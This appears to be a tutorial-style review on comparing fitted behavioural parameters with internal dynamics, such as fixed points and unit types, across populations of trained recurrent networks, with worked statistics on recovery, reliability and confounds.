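# Relating Fitted Behavioural Parameters to Internal Properties Across Many Independently Trained Networks

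## What it means to treat trained networks as individuals

An artificial neural network is a set of simple numerical units joined by weighted connections. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to those a task requires. Computational neuroscientists, who build mathematical models of brains, train such networks on the laboratory tasks given to people and animals, then inspect the trained networks for ideas about how a brain might perform those tasks. Most of them analyse a single network, or train several and average the results. Others treat each trained network as an individual, much as an experimenter treats each mouse as one subject, and ask whether differences in behaviour between the networks are related to differences inside them.

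In *Diverse and flexible behavioral strategies arise in recurrent neural networks*, Wierda, Dora and colleagues (2025) trained 200 networks to judge whether a series of flashes or clicks comes at a higher or lower rate than 12.5 per second. They used the same training procedure for every network but different random starting weights. All the networks learned the task, but some settle on an answer early in the trial and others take much longer. Treating the networks as individuals means asking which of their internal properties vary with this difference. Wierda, Dora and colleagues remark that most computational studies average over networks, which removes this kind of difference before anyone has examined it.

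### The network and its state

The networks in most of this work are recurrent neural networks (RNNs), whose state at each time step depends on the previous state and on the current input. The plainest type, which Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained by the thousand, has the update equation

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

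Here hₜ is the hidden state at step t, a list with one number for each unit, and xₜ is the input. The matrix W holds the weights between units, U holds the weights from the input to the units, and b is a list of constant offsets. The function tanh maps each result to a value between −1 and 1. The output is a weighted sum of the numbers in hₜ. Because each state feeds into the next, the network can retain an input from many steps earlier or add up weak evidence over time. Other recurrent architectures have longer equations, but all fit the general form hₜ = F(hₜ₋₁, xₜ).

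Training starts from random weights and usually presents examples in random order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, so two runs with identical settings but different seeds start with different weights and may end with different ones. A hyperparameter is a setting the researcher chooses before training, such as the number of units or the strength of regularization (a penalty that discourages large weights). Varying both seeds and hyperparameters quickly produces many networks. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) combined four architectures, two activation functions, three network sizes and four regularization strengths into 96 configurations and trained each with 30 seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

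An internal property is any number that a researcher computes from a network's activity, dynamics or weights. Some are counts, such as how many units respond differently before a "high" choice and a "low" one. Others describe how the network's state changes over time, and the basic concept for these is the fixed point.

### Fixed points and their stability

A fixed point is a state s that the update leaves unchanged while the input x stays constant, so F(s, x) = s. A network of one unit with weight w and no input, hₜ = tanh(w hₜ₋₁), shows why such states matter. If w is 0.5, the only fixed point is 0, and any starting value shrinks towards it. If w is 2, the fixed points are 0 and about ±0.96. A unit that starts slightly above 0 climbs to +0.96 and stays there, and one that starts slightly below 0 ends at −0.96. Changing only the weight from 0.5 to 2 therefore lets the network store one bit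 of memory, the direction in which it was last pushed.

The two outer points are stable, since nearby states return to them, and the point at 0 is unstable. The slope of the update at a fixed point determines its stability, because one step multiplies a small displacement by roughly that slope. The slope is 2 at 0, so small displacements double with each step, and about 0.17 at the outer points, where they shrink to about a sixth of their size.

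With many units the slope becomes a table of slopes, the Jacobian matrix J. Its entry Jᵢⱼ is the change in unit i's next value per small change in unit j's present value, and for the plain network above it equals (1 − sᵢ²)Wᵢⱼ. Close to the fixed point the dynamics are approximately linear:

hₜ − s ≈ J (hₜ₋₁ − s)

An eigenvector of J is a direction that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, and its eigenvalue λ is the factor by which it does so. (Eigenvalues can also come in complex pairs, which add a rotation.) After n steps, a displacement along that direction has been multiplied by λⁿ, so it shrinks if the magnitude of λ is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. A fixed point is therefore stable when every eigenvalue has magnitude below 1, and it is a saddle when some directions shrink and others grow.

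The eigenvalues also determine how quickly the network's state returns to a fixed point. With λ = 0.9 a displacement halves in about 7 steps, and with λ = 0.99 it takes about 69. Two networks might have the same number of fixed points, all stable, and still forget at very different rates, so an eigenvalue is a natural candidate for an internal property related to behaviour.

Many neuroscience papers write the network as a differential equation in continuous time, where a fixed point is stable when all eigenvalues have negative real part. *Learning fixed points of recurrent neural networks by reparameterizing the network model* (2023) compares this rule with the discrete-time rule, which requires all eigenvalues to have magnitude below 1, for a network that has the same fixed points in both forms. The continuous form has an extra decay term, which shifts each eigenvalue from λ to λ − 1, apart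 from a positive scale factor. If λ has magnitude below 1, then λ − 1 has negative real part, so stability in discrete time implies stability in continuous time. The converse is false, since λ = −2 is unstable in discrete time but becomes −3 in continuous time, which is stable.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, give a two-variable example in continuous time, in which x₁ changes at the rate (1 − x₁²)x₂ and x₂ at the rate x₁/2 − x₂. The system has fixed points at (1, ½), (−1, −½) and (0, 0). At each of the first two, both eigenvalues of the Jacobian are −1, so the points are stable. At the origin the eigenvalues are about −1.37 and 0.37, so the origin is a saddle. States approach it along one direction and leave along the other, moving to one of the two stable points depending on which side they leave from. A saddle can in this way separate two decisions or two memories.

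Running a network forward until it comes to rest finds stable points but misses saddles. Sussillo and Barak instead numerically minimise the system's squared speed, starting from states that the network visits during the task. This also finds slow points, where the system moves very slowly but does not stop, and they show that the linear approximation can still be useful there. The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies the approximation at true fixed points. As *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains, the theorem guarantees that a nonlinear system near a hyperbolic fixed point (one with no eigenvalue exactly on the border between growth and decay) behaves qualitatively like its linear version. The guarantee does not hold far from the fixed point.

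### Three models of behaviour

The other half of the comparison is behaviour. A trained network can produce thousands of choices, which a behavioural model condenses into a few parameters. Fitting means finding the parameter values that make the model best reproduce the observed choices or response times. Three models recur in this literature, each for a different kind of task.

For judgements about a graded stimulus, such as the flash rate above, the usual model is the psychometric curve. It gives the probability of answering "high" as a function of x, the distance of the stimulus from the category border:

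P(high) = γ₁ + (1 − γ₁ − γ₂) / (1 + exp[−a(x − b)])

The slope a measures how sharply choices change around the border. With the other parameters at zero, a stimulus 1 Hz above the border draws a "high" answer 88% of the time when a = 2 and 62% of the time when a = 0.5. The bias b shifts the whole curve. When b = 0.5, the two answers are equally likely for a stimulus half a hertz above the border. The lapse rates γ₁ and γ₂, which many fits leave out, are the error rates that remain on the low and high sides however extreme the stimulus is.

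*Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* uses the term "lapse" only for errors at the flat ends of the psychometric curve, because mistakes on the easiest stimulus in an experiment may reflect only low sensitivity or too narrow a range of stimuli. Even a good fit does not establish what causes the lapse rate. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses* attributes some apparent lapses to the influence of earlier trials.

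When the network must learn from reward, the standard model is the Rescorla–Wagner learner with a softmax choice rule. Wilson and Collins (2019), in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*, explain it with two slot machines, one of which pays out on 20% of plays and the other on 80%. The learner keeps an estimated value Q for each machine and, after playing one, moves its value towards the reward r that came out:

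Qₜ₊₁ = Qₜ + α(rₜ − Qₜ)

The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the surprise that goes into the new estimate. If a machine starts at value 0 and pays 1 five times running, its value reaches 0.41 with α = 0.1 and 0.97 with α = 0.5. A high learning rate therefore means that recent outcomes dominate and older ones fade fast. The softmax rule turns the values of the two machines into a choice:

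P(A) = exp[βQ(A)] / (exp[βQ(A)] + exp[βQ(B)])

The inverse temperature β sets how strictly choices follow the values. If two machines have values of 0.8 and 0.2, the better one gets 50% of the plays with β = 0, 65% with β = 1, and 95% with β = 5.

The drift-diffusion model accounts for choices and response times together. It describes a decision as a noisy running total of evidence y that starts between two boundaries, +z and −z, and ends when it reaches one of them:

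dy = μ dt + σ dB

The drift rate μ is the average speed at which evidence builds towards the correct answer, σ dB is random noise, and the boundary z is the amount of evidence that triggers a response. (Other authors quote the full distance between the boundaries, which is 2z.) The usual version adds a starting point, which can favour one answer, and a non-decision time for perceiving the stimulus and carrying out the response. For an unbiased start, *A comparative study of drift diffusion and linear ballistic accumulator models* gives formulas that reduce to

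mean decision time = (z/μ) tanh(zμ/σ²)

error rate = 1 / (1 + exp[2zμ/σ²])

A lower drift rate makes decisions slower and less accurate, while a higher boundary trades speed for accuracy.

### Fitted parameters and direct measures

Fitting a drift-diffusion model can distinguish networks that have nearly the same mean response time. With σ = 1, a network with drift rate μ = 1 and boundary z = 1 takes 0.76 time units on average to decide and makes 12% errors. Halving the drift rate raises the mean time to 0.92 and the error rate to 27%. Raising the boundary to 1.14 instead raises the mean time to 0.93 but lowers the error rate to 9%. A researcher who recorded only mean response time would put the two slower networks in the same class, although one gathers evidence poorly and the other requires more evidence before deciding. *A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making*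 (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) gives a similar example of two groups of patients who respond equally slowly, one out of caution and the other because disease has slowed their movements.

Mean response time is a behavioural measure, computed directly from behaviour, whereas drift rate is a behavioural parameter, defined only relative to a model. A single study often uses both kinds. Wierda and colleagues fitted the slope and bias of a psychometric curve to each network, but measured speed by averaging response times on correct trials. Several of the population studies use only direct measures. Huang and colleagues, for example, measured each network's error when trials ran longer than in training.

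The EZ diffusion model is a borderline case of parameter fitting. *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* (van Ravenzwaaij, Donkin and Vandekerckhove, 2016) describes how the model uses formulas to calculate a drift rate, a boundary separation and a non-decision time from the mean and variance of response times and the percentage of correct answers, without searching for a best fit. The results still count as behavioural parameters because they can be interpreted only through the diffusion model.

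Neither behavioural measures nor fitted parameters are always better. A measure requires few assumptions about how the network made its choice, but it does depend on conventions. For example, researchers must define when a network has responded, and Wierda and colleagues recorded a decision once the two outputs differed by more than 0.2. A parameter can separate causes that a measure combines, provided that the model describes the behaviour reasonably well. The fitting routine returns a value even when the model describes the behaviour poorly. Wilson and Collins warn that modelling is rarely informative when simpler analyses of the behaviour show no sign of the effect.

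The names of fitted parameters can also mislead. A fitted learning rate of 0.3 means that the network's choices resemble those of a Rescorla–Wagner learner with α = 0.3. This does not show that the network stores a value and updates it by 30% of the prediction error. Researchers still have to find out whether anything inside the network corresponds to the parameter.

### One network taken apart, many networks compared

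The older way to study a trained network is to reverse-engineer it. Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. They found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each combination of the three bits, and most of the others were saddles with a single unstable direction. To test whether the saddles were involved in switching between memories, they chose one transition between two memories and varied the strength of the pulse in small steps. As the pulse grew stronger, the network's state passed closer to a saddle, until it crossed over and settled in the new memory. This experiment provides evidence about mechanism that no correlation across networks could supply.

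Researchers who study one network cannot tell which parts of its mechanism come from the task and which come from that particular training run. For example, Sussillo and Barak found more than one saddle between some pairs of memories, but a single network cannot show whether another seed would produce the same extra saddles, or whether a network with fewer would behave differently. Huang and colleagues point out that researchers studying single networks have tended to assume that networks trained on the same task converge to similar solutions, and that this assumption often fails. They call it solution degeneracy when networks perform the task equally well but differ in their internals, or in their behaviour on inputs outside the training. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, found the same in image classifiers. They changed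 only the random starting weights, obtained similar accuracy with substantially different internal representations, and concluded that neuroscientists may need to base their inferences on groups of networks.

The population design uses the differences between networks as data. Each network contributes one row to a table of behavioural measures and internal properties, and the researcher tests whether the two vary together across networks. The logic comes from the study of people and animals. *Age-related changes in behavioural and neural variability in a decision-making task*, for instance, fits psychometric curves to the choices of mice and correlates the resulting bias, threshold and lapse rates with the animals' ages. Networks are easier to study in this way because researchers can inspect every unit and weight, and adding an individual takes only computing time.

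A correlation across trained networks does not show what causes what. If fast networks have more units of a certain type, the units may cause the speed, or something else, such as larger weights overall, may cause both. Researchers can test whether the units matter by silencing them in single networks and measuring how the speed changes. The two approaches work best together, because comparing many networks helps researchers choose which property to test.

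### Where the differences come from

How to interpret a correlation depends on why the networks differ. When only the random seed varies, the differences arise by chance under a fixed procedure, like those between genetically identical animals raised in the same conditions. This is the cleanest case, but the networks may differ only slightly, and researchers don't choose which properties vary.

Varying hyperparameters gives the researcher control and usually makes the networks differ more, but it also introduces a common cause. A stronger weight penalty could slow a network's responses and, separately, reduce the number of active units. The two would then correlate even if neither influenced the other. A study that includes several seeds for each setting can at least check whether the relation also holds among networks with the same hyperparameters.

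In other studies, researchers train each network to reproduce the choices of one person or animal, including the mistakes, rather than to give correct answers. Differences between the individuals then contribute to behavioural differences between the networks, and researchers hope that each network's internals describe something about its individual. Seeds and hyperparameters still matter in this design, because two networks fitted to the same person can differ internally. Unless the internals differ more between individuals than between seeds, they don't describe any particular individual.

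In all of these designs, universality, the recurrence of the same internal solution across independently trained networks, limits which internal properties can correlate with differences in behaviour. If every network that remembers three bits has eight stable fixed points, we may learn a good deal about the task from that number, but it cannot explain why one network responds faster than another. Any explanation must involve properties that vary between networks, such as the eigenvalues at those points or the positions of the saddles between them.

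## How behaviour and internals are measured and correlated across networks

A researcher might suspect that an eigenvalue at a fixed point explains why some networks respond faster than others. Mistakes in training the networks, measuring them or correlating the results can hide a real relation or produce a spurious one.

### Training and testing the population

Researchers first train every network to the same performance criterion. Wierda and colleagues tested each network on 1,024 new trials after every 500 training steps. They stopped training once the network waited for the stimulus on at least 90% of trials and chose correctly on at least 80% of those. They discarded any network that did not meet this criterion within 10,000 steps.

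A minimum-accuracy criterion excludes networks that never learned the task, but the remaining networks still differ in accuracy. Selecting networks this way can also create correlations. Suppose accuracy depends on two unrelated properties, and a network passes only if their sum is high enough. Among the networks that pass, those with a low value of one property must have a high value of the other, so the two are negatively correlated. To judge how serious this effect might be, readers need to know how many networks failed.

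After training, the researcher freezes the weights and runs each network on new test trials. Freezing prevents the network from changing during the test, which is impossible with a person. *Improving the Reliability of the Pavlovian Go/No-Go Task*, for instance, reports large practice effects, with people's fitted sensitivity to reward and punishment rising almost threefold between the first session and another three days later. A frozen network does not drift in this way, although its choices can still vary from trial to trial because of noise in its inputs or units. Test trials also take little compute, and Wierda and colleagues generated 8,192 for each network.

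### Fitting by maximum likelihood

The standard way to fit a behavioural model is maximum likelihood. For any candidate parameter values θ, the model assigns a probability to each choice cₜ that the network actually made, given what came before. The fitting routine looks for the values that maximise the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

LL(θ) = Σₜ ln P(cₜ | earlier trials, θ)

If one set of parameter values gives three observed choices the probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the sum of their natural logarithms is −1.53. Another set that gives them 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6 fits better, with a sum of −1.22, because the logarithm falls steeply at low probabilities and the first set gave the third choice only 0.3.

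Most fitting routines start from a guess and adjust it until no small change improves the fit, so they can stop at a local maximum. Wilson and Collins advise starting the search from many random points and keeping the best result. This matters more than usual in a population study, because if the search fails more often for one type of network than another, the failures can look like a difference in behaviour.

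Wierda and colleagues instead used a standard least-squares function to fit the curve to the proportion of "high" answers at each frequency. With thousands of trials per network, the fitting method probably makes little difference for such a simple curve.

### Parameter recovery

Before interpreting the fitted values, the researcher should use parameter recovery to check that the fitting procedure can find the right ones. This means simulating choices from the behavioural model with known parameters, fitting the model to those choices, and comparing the results with the known values. *Computational modelling of social cognition and behaviour* gives the example of a simulated learner with learning rate α = 0.2 and inverse temperature β = 3. If the procedure works, the fit should return values close to these.

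Wilson and Collins ran this test 1,000 times on the Rescorla–Wagner learner, with two slot machines and 1,000 trials per run. Recovery was fairly good overall and best for β between 1 and 10. Estimates of α were worse outside that range. When β is near 0, choices are almost random whatever the learner has learned, so they contain little information about α. When β is very high, the learner nearly always picks the machine it values more, so raising β barely changes its choices. Researchers should therefore run the test with parameter values like those they obtain from their networks.

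Parameters are often harder to recover when a model has more of them. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), which used a seven-parameter model of how people learn one another's values, the overall correlation between true and recovered parameters was 0.63, and some parameters were recovered better than others.

A more dangerous failure occurs when the estimate of one parameter depends on the true value of another. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) reports a case in which, for true learning rates above 0.5, the average estimate hardly changed with the true rate and depended mainly on noise in the final choice. In a population of networks with this problem, an internal property that affected only choice noise would correlate with the fitted learning rate, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that it was related to learning. Wilson and Collins recommend simulating data with independent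 parameters and checking whether the recovered parameters correlate with each other.

In one test in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026), refitting simulated data reduced the median of a measure of individual differences from 0.43 to 0.25. This bias alone need not affect correlations, because shrinking every value by the same factor would leave them unchanged. But the rank correlation between original and refitted values was only 0.59, so the procedure often put individuals in the wrong order, which is a more serious problem for a population study.

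Accounting for side preferences or response times can improve parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins simulated learners with a preference for one side, and recovered both α and β much better when the fitted model included that preference. *Modeling decision dynamics disentangles working memory, cognitive control and reinforcement learning* found that models fitted only to choices overestimated learning rates, whereas a model of both choices and response times recovered its parameters better despite having more of them.

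It also helps to know whether poor recovery comes from noise or from the model itself. *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of motivation* repeated its recovery test on simulated data without noise. Estimates of the average value that people placed on a set of items improved, but estimates of how much the values varied between items remained poor, which suggested that the model had more parameters than the task could determine. A researcher who studies networks can fix a noise problem by running more test trials, but having too many parameters requires a different task or a simpler model.

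### When the behavioural model is wrong

Parameter recovery is a best case, because the simulated choices come from the same model that the researcher then fits. Trained networks and people are not Rescorla–Wagner learners, so such a model can miss structure in their choices. In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues collected choices among four options from 862 people, fitted models to most of these people, and predicted the choices of the rest. The best of many standard reinforcement-learning models predicted 60.6% of the held-out choices and a recurrent network predicted 68.3%, compared with 25% for guessing. The choices therefore had a regular structure that the best standard model could not represent.

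When a behavioural model is misspecified, its fitted parameters absorb some of the structure it lacks. This may be one reason parameters with the same name do not always agree. In *Learning Rates Are Not All the Same*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues compared the same people across three tasks and found that measures of decision noise generalised fairly well but learning rates did not. A correlation between an internal property and a network's learning rate might likewise hold only for the task and behavioural model used to estimate that rate.

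Researchers usually compare several models, but they also need to test whether the comparison can identify the correct one. In model recovery, they simulate data from each model, fit all the models to each data set, and count how often the comparison selects the model that generated the data. *Cognitive Effort in the Two-Step Task* (2025) found that when its fullest model generated the data, the comparison often selected simpler models whose learning rules it contained. If the same happened in a population of networks, differences in which model was selected would not be good evidence that the networks used different strategies.

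The model that fits best may still describe behaviour badly. Wilson and Collins report a case where the simulated subject learned from reward and changed its choices when the better option became the worse one. A model that repeated past choices fitted these data better than one that responded to the last reward. But the repeating model took no account of reward, so it could not switch when simulated. Simulating the fitted model and comparing its behaviour with the network's is therefore a better check than the fit score alone.

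If a network outputs choice probabilities, no model can predict its choices better than those probabilities do. The gap between them and the behavioural model's predictions directly measures the model's misspecification. If this gap varies with the internal property, the fitted parameters may differ between networks partly because the model suits some networks better than others.

Small changes to the behavioural model can change a result. Wierda and colleagues used the psychometric slope as their measure of accuracy and found fewer choice-selective units in accurate networks than in inaccurate ones. When they added lapse rates to the curve, the difference was no longer significant. They point out that the slope then excludes the errors that the lapse rates account for, so the two analyses define accuracy differently. Reporting both would be safer than choosing one after seeing the results.

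### Choosing an internal property

The numbering of units in a network is arbitrary. If we swap units 3 and 17 and move all their connections with them, the outputs stay the same. In another training run, a unit with the role of unit 3 may have any number or not exist at all. Comparing the activity of unit 3 across networks is therefore useless.

A usable property must have the same value however the units are renumbered. The number of choice-selective units meets this requirement, and so do the eigenvalues of the Jacobian J. Renumbering turns J into PJPᵀ, where P is a matrix that only reorders entries, and the two matrices have identical eigenvalues. Mehrer and colleagues used the table of differences between a network's responses to every pair of test images. Each entry compares two whole activity patterns, so renumbering the units does not change the table.

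Such a table contains far too many numbers to correlate with one behavioural parameter. The researcher has to reduce it to a single number per network, such as the average distance between patterns for "high" and "low" stimuli. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* used two summaries of this kind. One was how accurately a simple classifier could read a feature of the stimulus, such as its shape, from the activity. The other was how well a classifier trained under some conditions worked under different ones. (Measures of similarity between two networks are a separate matter, since they describe pairs.)

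The definition of an internal property can matter as much as the behavioural model. Wierda and colleagues' result about unit types, for example, depends on how they classified the units. They first used each unit's average firing rate in each condition. When they instead used how well each unit's activity distinguished choices or senses, nearly all units were classed as mixed, and the differences between fast and slow networks were no longer significant.

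### Why the network is the sample

Wierda and colleagues studied 200 networks, each with 150 units and 8,192 test trials. That makes 30,000 units and about 1.6 million trials, but a claim about differences between networks has a sample size of 200, because all the units and trials of one network come from the same training run. Another thousand trials would make the estimate of one network's speed more precise, but would not show whether other networks with the same internal property are also fast.

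If a researcher treated every unit as an independent observation, a correlation of about 0.01 would pass the usual significance test. Pairs of networks cause a similar problem. Ten networks form 45 pairs, but each network appears in nine of them, so the pairs are not independent.

With one row per network, the usual test of a correlation r across n networks uses

t = r √[(n − 2) / (1 − r²)]

The table gives the smallest correlation that reaches p < 0.05 in a two-sided test. It also shows r², the share of variance in one measure accounted for by a straight-line relation with the other, and the 95% confidence interval around an observed correlation of 0.3.

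| Networks | Smallest significant r | r² at that value | 95% interval if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.28 | 8% | 0.02 to 0.53 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 2% | 0.17 to 0.42 |
| 500 | 0.09 | 0.8% | 0.22 to 0.38 |

In a population of 500 networks, a statistically significant correlation may account for less than 1% of the variance. If mean response times have a standard deviation of 100 ms across networks, using a property that correlates with them at 0.09 to predict a network's response time reduces the typical error from 100 ms to 99.6 ms. Wierda and colleagues found a correlation of −0.42 between the number of choice-selective units and response time. A correlation of that size explains only 18% of the variance and, in the same example, would reduce the typical error to 91 ms.

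Researchers can make almost any non-zero correlation statistically significant by training more networks, since each one takes little compute. Wierda and colleagues gave this as a reason for stopping at 200 networks. Limiting the number seems the wrong remedy, though, because a larger population also gives a more precise estimate. It is better to train many and report the correlation with its uncertainty interval.

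By contrast, a study with a small population of 50 networks would miss a true correlation of 0.3 nearly half the time. Studies that did detect it would tend to overestimate it, because only observed correlations above 0.28 would be significant.

### How unreliable measures shrink a correlation

The reliability of a measure is the share of its variance across networks that reflects real differences between them, with the rest due to estimation error. If the errors in two measures are independent, the expected correlation is

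r observed = r true × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

If the true correlation between a learning rate and an internal property is 0.5, and their measurements have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, the observed correlation will be about 0.5 × √0.48 = 0.35. This reduces the share of variance explained from 25% to 12%, and the chance of detecting the relation with 50 networks from about 96% to 70%.

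Reliabilities of this size are realistic, at least in people. In *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, Pike, Board and colleagues (2026) gave five decision tasks to 548 people and retested 115 of them two weeks later. Most parameters had excellent recovery, but the average test–retest reliability of the individual estimates was only 0.43. It rose to 0.64 when they fitted both sessions in one model that accounted for the uncertainty of each estimate. The same approach raised the strongest absolute correlation between similar parameters in different tasks from 0.23 to 0.35.

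A null result is weak evidence when reliability is very low. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) simulated participants who differed from one another and whose judgements were as unreliable as those in its first experiment (reliability 0.22). Allowing for these differences improved the fitted models little or not at all. The failure to find one kind of individual difference in the real data was therefore no evidence that such differences were rare.

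For a frozen network, the researcher can estimate reliability by fitting the model to two separate sets of test trials and correlating the results across networks. If the correlation is 0.6 and errors on different trials are independent, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a reliability of 0.75 with twice as many trials and 0.94 with ten times as many. Extra trials reduce only random error, so they do not correct a fitted learning rate that actually measures choice noise.

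Reliability also depends on how much the networks differ. With an error variance of 0.5, a true variance of 1 gives a reliability of 0.67, but a true variance of 0.25 gives only 0.33. Networks that differ only in their seed may vary little, so they can need more test trials than a more varied population to reach the same reliability. Dividing an observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities estimates the true correlation but magnifies the sampling error.

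All this assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If the researcher computes both from the same noisy trials, a chance fluctuation can affect both and inflate the correlation. Using one set of trials for behaviour and another for the internal property avoids this.

### How pooling settings can create a correlation

Suppose a researcher trains 50 networks at each of three strengths of weight penalty, and measures an internal property x and a behavioural parameter y in each network. The averages of x and y are (0, 0) with the weak penalty, (1, 1) with the medium one and (2, 2) with the strong one. Within each group, x and y each have variance 1 and are unrelated to each other.

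The three group means have variance 2/3 in each measure, and their covariance is also 2/3. Over all 150 networks, each measure has variance 1 + 2/3 = 5/3, while the covariance comes entirely from the group means. The pooled correlation is therefore (2/3) / (5/3) = 0.4, with p below one in a million, even though x and y are independent among networks with the same penalty.

Pooling can also hide a relation. If the correlation within each group is 0.5 but the group means are (0, 2), (1, 1) and (2, 0), the pooled correlation is −0.1.

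The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean from each measure and correlate what remains. In the first example this gives 0, and in the second 0.5. A mixed model, a regression with both shared and group-specific terms, estimates the relations within and between groups together:

yᵢⱼ = a + b(xᵢⱼ − x̄ⱼ) + c x̄ⱼ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here i indexes the network and j the hyperparameter setting, x̄ⱼ is the average of x in that setting, uⱼ is an offset shared by all networks with the setting, and eᵢⱼ is what remains. The slope b describes networks with the same setting, and c describes the averages of different settings. In the first example, b is 0 and c is 1. A mixed model that includes x without this split gives one slope that blends b and c.

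The relation between settings may be interesting because it describes how the penalty changes both measures. But its sample size is closer to the number of settings than to the number of networks. Three settings provide only three pairs of averages, however many seeds the researcher runs for each. With so few settings, it is better to give each one its own intercept and estimate only b.

### Overall performance as a common cause

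Even networks with identical settings may differ in how well they have learned the task, and better learning can change both behaviour and internals. Mehrer and colleagues followed image classifiers through training and found that internal representations grew less alike across networks as performance improved. Networks stopped at different stages of training would therefore vary in both performance and representations, and many internal properties might correlate with behaviour simply because both change with training.

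The usual check is a partial correlation, which removes from two measures whatever a straight-line relation with a third can predict:

r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

In the study by Wierda and colleagues, networks with more "silent" units, which fire less during the stimulus than before it, were slower (r = 0.49) and more accurate (r = 0.36). Slower networks were also more accurate (r = 0.47). Partial correlations calculated from these values are about 0.39 between silent units and response time, adjusting for accuracy, and about 0.17 between silent units and accuracy, adjusting for response time. These figures are approximate because the study used rank correlations for the units and an ordinary correlation for speed and accuracy. Silent units thus seem more closely related to speed than to accuracy.

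Adjusting for performance can also mislead. If an internal property affects speed through accuracy, adjusting for accuracy removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure. If the property and speed each affect accuracy, the adjustment can create a correlation between them, just as a training criterion can. Researchers cannot determine which case holds from the correlations alone, so they have to decide which is plausible.

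### Many tests and held-out networks

Researchers can measure an almost unlimited number of internal properties in a trained network. If they test five properties against three behavioural measures, and the 15 tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at p < 0.05 is 54%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here giving 0.0033. The Holm–Bonferroni method, which Wierda and colleagues used, applies that threshold to the smallest p-value, divides 0.05 by 14 for the next smallest, and continues in this way until a p-value exceeds its threshold. It gives the same protection against false positives as the Bonferroni correction and detects somewhat more real effects.

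Pike and colleagues tested 153 correlations between parameters and used a significance threshold of 0.05/153. With 200 networks, a correlation would have to reach about 0.25 to be significant at that threshold, compared with 0.14 for a single test at 0.05.

These corrections cover only the tests that the researcher counts, not the selectivity rules, time windows and behavioural models they tried and abandoned. A better safeguard is to explore one set of networks, fix every detail of the analysis, and then repeat it once on networks not used in the exploration. If 20 properties are unrelated to behaviour, the largest of their correlations across 50 networks will typically be about 0.3 in absolute value. The property that produced it will usually have a correlation much closer to zero in a second set of 50.

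The held-out networks must come from new training runs, because testing the old networks on new trials would reproduce any chance pattern in the original sample of networks. If the claim is meant to hold for other hyperparameters, some held-out networks should use settings that the original networks did not.

### What an intervention adds

Even when a correlation survives all these checks, testing whether the internal property causes the behaviour requires an intervention. The researcher alters the property in a trained network and reruns the test trials. Because each network is compared with itself, stable differences between networks, including seed, hyperparameters and overall performance, cannot explain a change in behaviour.

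Wierda and colleagues added a constant input to one group of units at a time and compared each network's behaviour with and without it on 2,048 trials. Although slow networks had more silent units, extra input to those units did not change response times. They suggest that the number of silent units matters more than their activity. The number might also only reflect some other difference, such as how many of the remaining units take part in the decision.

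Results for choice-selective units were harder to interpret. Fast networks had more of them, and extra input to these units made networks faster, consistent with that correlation. But silencing the same units also made networks faster. Wierda and colleagues propose that these units normally help the network gather evidence for longer, and that too much input pushes them out of their useful range. Large interventions can put a network into states it never enters on its own, so the strength is worth varying in small steps. Silencing an equal number of randomly chosen units would show whether the effect is specific to choice-selective units.

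An intervention within a network also tests something slightly different from a correlation across networks. Silencing a group of units might slow every network, even if natural differences in the group's size don't explain why some networks are slower than others. Comparing the sizes of the two effects helps show whether the units account for the correlation. If each additional unit is associated with a response 2 ms faster across networks, removing five units from one network should slow it by roughly 10 ms. A much smaller effect suggests that most of the correlation has another source, although other units may also have compensated for the loss.

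## Theory of what behaviour reveals about a network's internals

Knowing a network's output for every possible input would not determine its weights or activity, because many different networks produce exactly the same outputs. For some simple kinds of network, theorists have worked out how much the weights and activity can differ while the outputs stay the same, and what removes this freedom. Their results help to predict which internal properties could vary with behaviour across a population of networks, and which could vary without affecting behaviour.

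### Different weights, identical outputs

A network of 128 units can be renumbered in 128!, or about 10²¹⁵, ways without changing its outputs. In a network with tanh units, the sign of a unit's activity can also be reversed without changing the outputs, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). This requires reversing the sign of the unit's offset and of every weight that connects it to the inputs, the outputs and the other units. Both renumbering and sign reversal preserve the eigenvalues of the Jacobian and the distances between activity patterns. But a sign reversal can turn a unit that is more active before "high" choices into one that is more active before "low" choices, so a count of only one of these types is a poor internal property for a tanh network.

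Linear networks, whose units add up their inputs without applying a function such as tanh, have much more freedom. Suppose a first layer of weights W₁ turns an input x into hidden activity W₁x, and a second layer W₂ turns this into the output W₂W₁x. If the task requires the output Mx, the weights must satisfy W₂W₁ = M. This fixes the product but not the factors. For any invertible matrix Q (one whose effect another matrix, Q⁻¹, can undo),

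(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁) = W₂W₁ = M

The new network has hidden activity QW₁x instead of W₁x, and its second layer exactly compensates for the change, so every output stays the same. Unlike renumbering, this can alter the representational geometry. For example, suppose two inputs produce the hidden patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and Q keeps the first pattern the same but moves the second to (1, 1). The angle between them falls from 90° to 45°, and the distance falls from 1.41 to 1.

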